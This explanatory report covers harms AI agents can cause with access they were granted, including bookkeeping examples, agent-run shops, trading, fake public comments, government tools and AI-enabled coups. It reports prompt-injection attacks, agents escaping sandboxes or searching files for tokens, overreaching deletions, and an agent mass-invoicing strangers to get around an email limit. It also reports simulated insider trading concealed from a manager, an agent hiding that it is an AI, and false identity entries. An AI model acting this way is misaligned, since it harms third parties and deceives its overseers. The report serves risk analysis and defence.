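# AI agents with broad access and little oversight: how they can do harm without escaping

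## What it means for an AI agent to act on granted access

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little or no step-by-step instruction. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a mailbox, a browser or a bank account. Since 2023, people and companies have given agents more and more tools, along with the logins and permissions needed to use them. An agent with this access can lose money, destroy records or aid a fraud without breaking into anything, because the systems it uses already accept its requests as legitimate.

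For years the word "agent" was too vague to be very useful. The programmer Simon Willison avoided it until most people seemed to use it to mean a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025).

### The loop

In an invented example, a family firm that sells building materials sets up an agent to keep its books. The owner connects it to the accounts mailbox, the accounting software and a payment tool linked to the firm's bank account, and gives it a standing instruction to pay suppliers on time and keep the books tidy.

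On Monday morning the software around the model sends it a block of text containing the owner's instruction, a description of each tool and the date. The model can only produce text, but some of that text can be a request in a fixed format, such as a search of the mailbox for unread invoices. The software recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the block of text. It sends the longer text back to the model, which produces another request, perhaps to look up the supplier in the ledger, and then another to schedule a payment. The cycle continues until the model produces a closing message or a question for the owner instead of a request.

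*Trustworthy agents*, by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around it; the tools; and the environment, which determines which files and systems the agent can reach. In its example, an agent filing receipts from a business trip has a hotel charge rejected for exceeding a nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive, and then carries on. Nobody had planned for it to use the shared drive. The agent is useful because it works out its steps as it goes, but this also means that whoever set it up could not have listed in advance everything it would access.

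### Where the authority comes from

None of this works unless the mail service, the accounting software and the bank accept the agent's requests. The agent therefore needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that a computer system accepts as proof that its holder may act.

The credential often comes from a person's own login, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets users open their accounts to another application without handing over a password (*Overlaying Governance*, 2026). To give an agent access to email, for example, the owner clicks "connect" and logs in to the mail service, which issues a token that the agent's software attaches to every later request. The token has a scope, such as reading mail but not deleting it. The service checks that the token is valid and that the scope covers the request. These checks don't establish whether the owner would have wanted a particular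 email sent. According to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, OAuth is also the main way of authorising agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

These login standards were built for people and fit agents badly. According to *AI Identity* (2026), when a firm applies OAuth to an agent without changes, the agent either replays the user's token or holds a broad key that never changes. In the first case, the bank's records show the user making every payment. Both make it hard to establish afterwards who did what.

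A firm can instead set up a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Firms have long run backups and payroll software this way. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, notes that a traditional service account has a fixed scope, while instructions in ordinary language steer an agent's behaviour, and outsiders can tamper with those instructions. Unlike a backup program, which does the same thing every night, an agent may use the same account to do something it has never done before.

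An agent can also get credentials that nobody gave it. Developers leave keys in configuration files, and office staff leave passwords in old emails. An agent that can read the file or the email has the credentials in it, even if nobody considered this when granting access.

The agent product usually adds permission settings that narrow what the credential would otherwise permit. In Anthropic's apps, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that Claude can read a calendar freely but has to ask before it sends an invitation. If the credential is too broad and the agent finds another way to use it, these settings don't limit what the agent can do.

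How this should work is still unsettled. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates two problems: establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and limiting how much of that person's authority it receives. Both get harder when one agent passes work to another. If the bookkeeping agent starts a second agent to chase late payers, it has to pass on some of its authority, and *Overlaying Governance* notes that OAuth was not designed to handle such chains efficiently. In *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and guesses that the answer will be a blend of the two. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can hold an agent to least privilege (only the access its current task needs) when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. NIST asked for public comment on the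 question in February 2026 and has since published a summary of the responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites more.

### Given, left open, taken

The owner of the building-materials firm gave the agent the payment tool on purpose. Suppose the firm's shared drive also has a payroll folder that every account in the company can open. The agent can see salaries there only because someone left the folder open by mistake. If the folder were instead locked and the agent exploited a flaw in the file server to get in, that would be escape, because the agent would have got past a barrier meant to confine it and reached a system nobody gave it access to.

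"Granted access" covers both the access people give an agent on purpose and the access they leave open by mistake. This report is about the harm an agent can do with that access alone. The mistakes deserve as much attention as the deliberate grants because they are easy to make and hard to notice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking. It also warns of organisations that review an agent's permissions only at the start.

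Real cases are not always clearly either escape or use of granted access. An agent might find the password to the payroll system in an old email. The owner gave it the mailbox on purpose but left the password there by mistake. The login page was still a barrier, and an agent that types in the password has gone through it. In a similar case at Anthropic, an agent whose login failed partway through a task searched configuration files for other tokens. *How we contain Claude across products* mentions models that escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs) to finish a job a user had set. It also describes the reverse, in which the sandbox held but a malicious file led Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account. The upload went through Anthropic's own service, which was on the list of permitted destinations.

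### Four ways to do harm with permission

Plain error is the most ordinary of them. The firm buys from Harlow Timber and from Harlow Tiles, an invoice arrives headed "Harlow", and the agent pays £18,000 to the wrong one. Clerks make this mistake too. The new risk comes from a familiar weakness of language models, their tendency to state false things with confidence. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, describe how tools turn these false statements from misinformation into actions, some of them irreversible, such as financial transfers. An agent that makes up an account number can send money to it, whereas a chatbot would only give its reader the wrong number.

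An agent can also have its facts right and misjudge how far its instructions go. One told to "keep the books tidy" might correctly identify every supplier the firm has not used for two years and delete their records, including those of a supplier with which the firm is in a legal dispute. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this overeager behaviour and reports a real case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (side copies of a codebase). The agent set about deleting the ones on the shared server, when the user may only have meant those on their own machine. Anthropic finds such behaviour hard to catch because there is no hostile reasoning behind it. Each step looks like sensible problem-solving, and the only fault is that the agent goes further than its instructions allowed.

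An outsider can exploit an agent's access to a bank account without having access themselves. For example, a stranger emails the accounts mailbox an invoice in a real supplier's name, adding that the supplier has changed banks and asking for its details to be updated before payment. The agent updates them and pays the stranger. This is prompt injection, text placed in a web page, email or file that an agent takes for an instruction.

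The pattern is much older than language models. Hardy named it in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to files in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

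No single line of code was at fault, and Hardy shows why the obvious repairs fail. Blocking the compiler from writing to the billing file would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Blocking it from the whole directory might stop someone with a proper right to put output there. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It carried authority from both the user who ran it and the company, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and confers the right to write to it. A user who wanted output in a file would have to supply a capability for it, and this user had none for the billing file.

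The bookkeeping agent is a confused deputy in this sense because it uses the owner's authority over the bank account to send money where the stranger chooses. It is in one respect more exposed than the compiler, which used the file name only to decide where to write. The owner's instruction and the stranger's email reach the model as parts of the same text, so it might take any sentence in the email as an order. The stranger also does not need an account with the firm. A capability would not fully solve the problem, because suppliers do change banks and the owner wants the agent to cope when they do.

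In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), researchers gave browser agents built on two commercial models ordinary tasks in a logged-in session, and put a two-sentence note on a page the agents would read. In all 73 attack runs without a defence, the agent approved a grant of access, or registered an automatic data connection, that its task had never mentioned. The researchers then had the service compare each request with what the user's task had named. This check, which ran outside the agents, stopped all 70 attempts, although the agents still sent the request every time.

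Sometimes the planted text reaches the agent through its own user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic commented that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same, which seems fair but is not very reassuring.

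An agent can also do harm by correctly following its owner's orders. For example, the owner of the firm might be behind on a loan and tell the agent to book sales that never took place, date them to last quarter and email the resulting accounts to the bank. A well-trained model might refuse. If it complies, it has stayed within its instructions and made no error, and no outsider has interfered. Access controls do little to prevent this, because the owner is entitled to give the order. They can do more when an employee asks for something the employee has no right to do. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, although the insider has no right to delete them. This is another example of a confused deputy,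 and a check on who is asking would stop it.

Anthropic's list of reasons why an agent might do damage has a different fourth entry, a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 the company wrote that it did not then see this in practice. Such a model could do harm with the same permissions as an agent in the other cases. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks in AI applications, states that too much agency allows damaging actions whatever causes the model to malfunction. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition of the list. Too much agency also allows damage when the owner is dishonest, a case OWASP's wording doesn't cover because the model need not malfunction.

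### What it does unasked and what it can reach

The danger an agent poses depends partly on its autonomy, which is how much it does unasked, and partly on its action space, which is what it can reach and change. The firm could let its agent run the books for a month without instructions but allow the payment tool only to draft payments for the owner to release. That agent would have a lot of autonomy and a modest action space. If the owner instead dictated each payment to an agent with unlimited authority over the account, the agent would have little autonomy, but it could still do harm by misreading one decimal point.

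OWASP lists excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy separately, which in effect divides the action space into functionality and permissions. A mailbox tool has excessive functionality if it can delete messages when the job is only to read them. If the tool can only read messages but logs in with an account that opens every mailbox in the firm, its permissions are excessive.

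Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product. The same model may therefore have much more autonomy in one company than in another. The researchers had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls by outside customers' software for autonomy and for risk, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Automated checks on whether a system was running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are a model's estimates, so they are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. They also rate only what an agent did, and its credentials may have allowed it to do much more.

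### Out of the box

The contrast between granted access and escape comes from an older debate, which assumed that a dangerous AI would start out with no access to anything. Goedecke's *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* (2026) retells the standard version, in which someone builds a powerful AI on a laptop with no internet connection. To reach the outside world, the AI must persuade its creator to "open the box". From the early 2000s, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would succeed. Others thought a careful keeper could contain it, but both sides assumed that someone would be trying to.

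In 2023 Microsoft put a chatbot that could read live web pages into its Bing search engine, and OpenAI released plugins that let ChatGPT call outside services. Both companies granted this access without any persuasion from the chatbots. Goedecke writes that since GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, people have been eager to give AI systems internet access, money and weapons, sometimes just to see what happens. Some people in AI safety have since regretted that their field spent far more time proving that "boxes", which isolate an AI from the outside world, are imperfect than asking companies to use them anyway, though it is doubtful that the companies would have listened.

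AI companies still build boxes to contain their agents, and Anthropic puts much of its engineering effort into them. But the companies also keep expanding what the agents inside may do. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine there. Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have made a failure less likely, but that the damage a single failure could do keeps growing.

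## What agents can do in the economy and in politics with the access they hold

To buy something, an agent needs a browser and a way to pay, such as a card number, a bank account with a transfer tool or an account with a payments company like Stripe. It finds the product, enters the delivery address and card details, and places the order. The card network checks the number and the spending limit, and the seller ships the goods. The usual limits are the balance, the cap on the card, the bank's fraud checks and a rule that a person must approve large purchases. A buyer can often get a card payment back, but can recover a bank transfer much less often.

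Agents now do this with real money. The most detailed public record comes from a series of small businesses that the startup Andon Labs has put agents in charge of since 2025.

### Shops run by agents

The first shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets and an iPad for payment. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could email only Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and, without telling the model, also acted as the wholesaler.

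The shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. It charged $3 for Coke Zero, which employees could get free from a staff fridge next to the shop. Employees repeatedly talked it into discounts. When one of them pointed out that almost every customer qualified for its staff discount, it agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It lost the most on metal cubes, which it bought in quantity and sold for less than it had paid. For a while it also told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

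On 31 March 2025, the Claude agent running a small shop in Anthropic's office described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused this behavior.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, in which the agent, Claudius, could always see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic still withheld a payment interface, so that Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, which made its prices higher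 and its promises more realistic.

Andon Labs then signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on sale. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront. By September 2026 Luna had $60,000 left, according to an SFGate reporter who visited the shop and is quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

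A café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona on Google's Gemini, started with about $21,000 in April 2026. Within a month it had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, according to Associated Press figures in Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. The spending included setup costs and 3,000 rubber gloves. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on an order for 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. An Andon Labs employee blamed the ordering mistakes on the limited amount of text the model can process at once, because the agent can't take old orders into account after they drop out of that text. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that on many of those days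 the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

These shops did not use the strongest models available, so the latest trial is a fairer test of what agents can do now. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devise and start five online businesses, with $1,000 apiece. Each business received a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, email, a browser and the ability to start further agents (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money. A business that printed funeral programmes lost the most, $503 (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*). Claude made 11 of the 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little.

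The same companies' models do far better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average. Real businesses have to find customers, and all 12 sales in the real trial came through paid Google advertisements. The trial was also short and unusually timed, lasting three days just before Christmas, and many human founders would not have succeeded in that time either.

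None of these agents could lose more money than its owner had put in, which limits some of the harm from running a business badly but doesn't protect outsiders. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a startup's test in which seven agents each got $300, an unlocked computer, a bank account and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours they earned nothing from customers and spent about $360, not counting the much larger cost of running the models. They also sent 2,797 emails, many of them to job seekers whose addresses an agent running on Grok 4.5 had collected from a public hiring thread. Andon Labs' rules had forbidden cold outreach, but the startup's agents had no comparable rule.

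### Promises and demands in a company's name

An agent needs even less access to make commitments on a company's behalf than to spend its money. A chat window or an email address is enough if customers treat the agent's messages as the company's own. The agent writes that an item will arrive on Friday or that a refund is due, and the customer acts on it. Companies normally limit what their human staff can promise with price lists, standard contracts and a rule about who may sign. An agent can have the same rules in its instructions and still make promises that break them.

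Claudius repeatedly made promises it should not have made. When an employee reported shoplifting, it offered them a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. In Andon Labs' trial of 15 businesses, Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it did not yet have. GPT-6.2 Astra made the opposite mistake and read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers. It is up to the courts whether a company must honour what its agent promises.

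An agent can also demand money it isn't owed. One of Bottleneck Labs' agents, running on the Chinese model Qwen 3.8, offered to audit people's software for a fee. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription to a second provider, which soon blocked it. It then noticed that Stripe emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice, so it issued 50 invoices to strangers for work nobody had ordered. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350. In its reasoning log, the agent considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". The startup stopped the agent and voided the invoices after recipients complained.

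Each tool worked as its provider intended. The limit covered only email, and nobody had thought of invoicing as a way to send messages. A company that restricts an agent one tool at a time can easily miss such combinations.

### Trading

To trade, an agent needs an account with a broker or an exchange and a key that lets software place orders. The agent reads prices and sends an order, which the exchange matches with a counterparty, often in a fraction of a second. A matched trade usually can't be cancelled, so getting out of the position means trading again at whatever price the market then offers. Brokers check orders against the client's funds and position limits before passing them on, and exchanges can halt trading. These controls exist because conventional trading programs have contributed to market crashes.

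Language models have traded real money on a small scale. In late 2025 the firm Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives on a live exchange. Two made a profit, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60% of its stake. These results are weak evidence about today's models, and six accounts over a few weeks were too small a sample to distinguish skill from luck.

A trading agent can also do harm by making money illegally. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated portfolio, told it that the firm was struggling and had a colleague pass it a tip about an unannounced merger. The model traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of runs, although its manager had told it that insider trading was forbidden, and it usually hid the reason from the manager. In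 a real firm, the trade would have been profitable but illegal, and the agent would have made it through an account the firm had opened for it.

In Project Vend, an Anthropic engineer proposed that the agent Claudius agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Claudius's "chief executive", a second agent named Seymour Cash, drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling the difference from the market price. A 1958 US law bans onion futures, and the agents dropped the plan only when another employee mentioned the law. They had no trading account, but they could have made the contract by agreeing to it over Slack.

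### Changing software that other firms run

An agent that maintains a widely used piece of software needs permission to change the code and publish it. It edits a file, runs the tests, merges the change and starts the release, and customers' computers then download the new version, often automatically. By giving the agent these permissions, the publisher lets it change the software on all of its customers' systems, even though those customers trusted the publisher and never gave the agent access themselves.

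Good engineering practice makes it harder to release a harmful software update. A second person reads the change, automated tests run against it, and the new version goes to a small share of machines before the rest. Publishers also keep the old version ready in case they need to restore it. An incident in July 2024 that involved no AI agent showed how much these safeguards matter. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it in under an hour and a half, but many of the affected machines needed repair by hand.

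The claim that an agent could cause an outage of that size so far rests on such precedents. Agents have damaged live systems at individual companies, and some, as at Anthropic, have enough access to take down an internal service. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier test by the lab in which an agent ran a live iPhone app for 24 hours and made several sound changes to its code. The app had 61 users at the start and 66 at the end, so a bad release would have affected very few people. An agent running an app with 60 million users would have much the same access, though the publisher would probably check releases more carefully.

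### Directing workers and other agents

An agent can ask people to do much of what it cannot do itself. To do so, it needs an account on a job site, a phone line, a messaging service and some link to payroll. Luna advertised its vacancies on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that telling them "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Mona gives the baristas in Stockholm instructions over Slack.

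Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Luna had dismissed the worker, which is roughly true. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so before it made the recommendation, staff asked it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

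Andon Labs, not Luna, is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). An ordinary company using an agent to avoid the work of managing people would have less reason than Andon Labs to review each of the agent's decisions.

It is unclear how much Luna directs. Luna told Sherwood News that it makes the strategic decisions and handles hiring, procurement and pricing. One of the clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that the arrangement was almost like running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Staff who use their own judgement are an effective check on a confused AI manager, at least while they feel free to ignore its instructions.

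In other respects, the clerks have less power than the agent. When two doctors visited in June to buy mugs, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty was not authorised to take their money. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

When an agent directs other agents, they don't use common sense to resist its instructions. Anthropic installed an agent called Seymour Cash to discipline Claudius, the shopkeeping agent. Seymour Cash cut discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Some mornings the staff found that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why the supervisor shared so many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. Clothius,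 an agent whose separate job was designing merchandise, did better.

### Forms, comments and reports

Public bodies accept many kinds of submissions from anyone who can fill in a form. An agent with a browser, an email address and its owner's details can apply for a licence, object to a planning application or file a complaint, and an official then has to deal with it. Mona obtained permits for the café's outdoor seating this way. An agent can also use this access to report someone to the authorities, and one has already sent the police a false tip. The usual safeguards are identity checks, fees and the official's own reading of the form. Many consultations deliberately omit identity checks and fees because governments want citizens to be able to take part easily.

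People used conventional software to exploit this openness long before agents could. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry submitted about 8.5 million in the names of real people, most of whom had not agreed to it. A 19-year-old student sent 7.7 million more under invented names.

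Many of those fakes were easy to spot because they repeated the same text. Language models can word each one differently. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, Weiss (2019) used GPT-2, a weak model by present standards, to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted 1,001 of them, more than half of all the comments received, and later withdrew them. When he asked people to tell the generated comments from real ones, they did about as well as they would have by guessing.

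Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the others. The legislators answered the GPT-3 emails only slightly less often, by less than two percentage points.

Large numbers of comments from invented supporters take up staff time at US agencies and hide the comments of people who know something about the subject. In principle they should not affect decisions, because agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments and not the number of supporters. AI agents mainly add persistence, because an agent with a standing instruction could watch for new consultations and respond to each one, whereas Weiss had to generate and submit his comments as a project.

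### Accounts that argue and organise

Running a network of false accounts takes more preparation, because the operator has to obtain accounts, and often phone numbers, that a platform will accept. An agent can then read a discussion, choose which account should join in, write in that account's style and come back to answer replies. Platforms look for accounts that share an internet address or act in coordination, and they can demand further proof of identity.

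Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where members invite others to change their minds, without telling the members. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a trauma counsellor. According to a draft of the results, the comments succeeded several times as often as those of human members, but the researchers did not publish it after an outcry. They had checked the comments before posting them, so the experiment is better evidence of how persuasively AI can write than of what agents can do unattended.

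Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a firm selling political influence had used Claude to manage more than a hundred false personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. Claude decided what each account should write and when it should comment on, share or like posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though none of their posts went viral. Some people argue that larger and better-coordinated networks would sway elections, but this has not been shown.

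Bottleneck Labs' agents show, on a tiny scale, how such efforts succeed and fail. The agent that audited software persuaded a real programmer to recommend its service on X in exchange for a free audit. The other agent sent mass emails, and one recipient started a public thread to ask who else was getting them. Complaints like this led the startup to intervene.

### Decisions inside government

Inside a ministry, access to files can matter as much as access to money. A model that reads and ranks contracts, benefit claims or staff records can influence which contracts are cancelled, which claims are refused and who is dismissed, even if it has no power to make those decisions. An official who has that power acts on the ranking. The official's judgement, appeal procedures and the courts are supposed to be the safeguards.

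The best-documented case is at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office then run by Elon Musk, assigned a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, to the task. He had no background in health care or government and finished a first version of an AI tool on his second day. The tool applied the label "munchable" to contracts the department could supposedly do without.

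ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and showed it to half a dozen experts, who all found it flawed. The code passed only about the first 2,500 words of each contract to an outdated OpenAI model, and instructed the model to spare "direct patient care" without explaining how the department works or which contracts the law requires. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It also marked part of the department's own purchasing system as "munchable". In all, the tool flagged over 2,000 contracts.

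Lavingia told ProPublica that no contract ended "without human review", and the department says its experts and senior staff examined each decision several times. Staff said the process was so opaque that they could not tell who had made the decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, before the tool existed, they had to justify a contract in 255 characters or fewer. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that the department had not disclosed AI's role.

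ProPublica found that the department cancelled at least two dozen of the 2,000 flagged contracts, including one for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research. This alone does not establish that the tool affected which contracts were cancelled, because two dozen is about 1.2% of those flagged, and the department says it cancelled nearly 600 of its 76,000 contracts overall, or about 0.8%. The real overlap could be much larger. ProPublica later reported that two senators who asked for a full list complained that the one they received was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

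The tool was barely an agent, since it only read documents and produced a list. The damage it could do depended on how much the officials who received the list relied on it, which is still unknown.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Diella's title is symbolic, because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18 (TechBriefly, 2025).

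The system has had much less power than its title suggests. When Rama launched the procurement project, he told Scan TV's audience that it would start with recruiting specialists. In the Media and Information Agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister gives the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. In November 2026 Rama was still announcing the change, promising in Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026) that everything would pass through Diella. A second assistant, "Gjoni", is to join Diella, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

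Diella's critics worry more about the people behind it than about machine error. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for the misuse of public money. 24 ore's *OCCRP* relays a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a group of investigative journalists, that the state agency that built Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. A system that nobody can bribe offers little protection if someone dishonest decides what it reads and how it scores the bids.

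Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, is an older precedent for automating decisions about benefits. It used a simple calculation, without any AI, to raise unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Evidence that AI is used to decide dismissals is thin. NBC News reported in February 2025 that the US government would use a language model to assess federal workers' accounts of their week's work, but Elon Musk denied it.

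### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

In all these government cases, some official could still have said no. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what happens when no such official is left. A leader who wants to seize power unlawfully, or keep it after losing an election, needs the help of many people. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, and officials have to pass on orders and pay the soldiers. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

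If AI systems can do the work of these soldiers and officials, a leader can replace them with systems loyal only to the leader and no longer needs anyone's consent. No system has to escape for this to happen. A lawful government could give these posts to AI systems one at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost, and the danger would become obvious only when someone gave an unlawful order. *AI-Enabled Coups* also describes how a company's leaders could build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later deploys, and how a small group could keep the strongest models for itself.

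The argument assumes AI far more capable and reliable than today's agents, including machines that can do a soldier's physical work. An agent that forgets its own attendance policy is too unreliable to replace the soldiers needed to hold a capital city. Office work may require less capable AI, however, and a leader who controlled only the payroll, records and official communications through AI would already depend on fewer people.

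The main reply is that developers choose in training how obedient an agent will be. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose building agents to refuse unlawful orders, much as the law expects soldiers and officials to do. Such an agent might refuse more dependably than a frightened conscript, because it would have no family to threaten and no career to lose. Current models differ in what they will refuse. In Andon Labs' trial of 15 businesses, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused because it would be "a false statement about identity".

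Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept much of this. They want rules that stop AI from assisting a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and governments that buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. It is still disputed whether anyone could stop a determined leader from ordering a version that does not refuse. A leader has to replace reluctant officers one by one, and others will notice, but a single update changes every copy of a model at once. The law may also be unclear in the critical hours before a court rules. An officer can stall during that time, but whether an agent would stall or comply depends on what its developer decided beforehand.

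## The view that granted access will do serious harm first

Some researchers expect agents to do serious economic or political harm with the access people give them before any AI becomes able to escape human control permanently. They think agents about as capable as today's would be dangerous once people had connected them to enough bank accounts, records and live systems. Their argument therefore does not depend on a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or less.

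Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, made an early version of the case, at about the time ChatGPT gained its first plugins. They did not try to draw a line between agents and other software. Instead they listed four traits that make a system more agentic:

- underspecification, meaning that it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
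- directness of impact, meaning that it affects the world with no person in between
- goal-directedness, meaning that it acts as if it were pursuing a measurable objective
- long-term planning, meaning that its decisions build on one another over time

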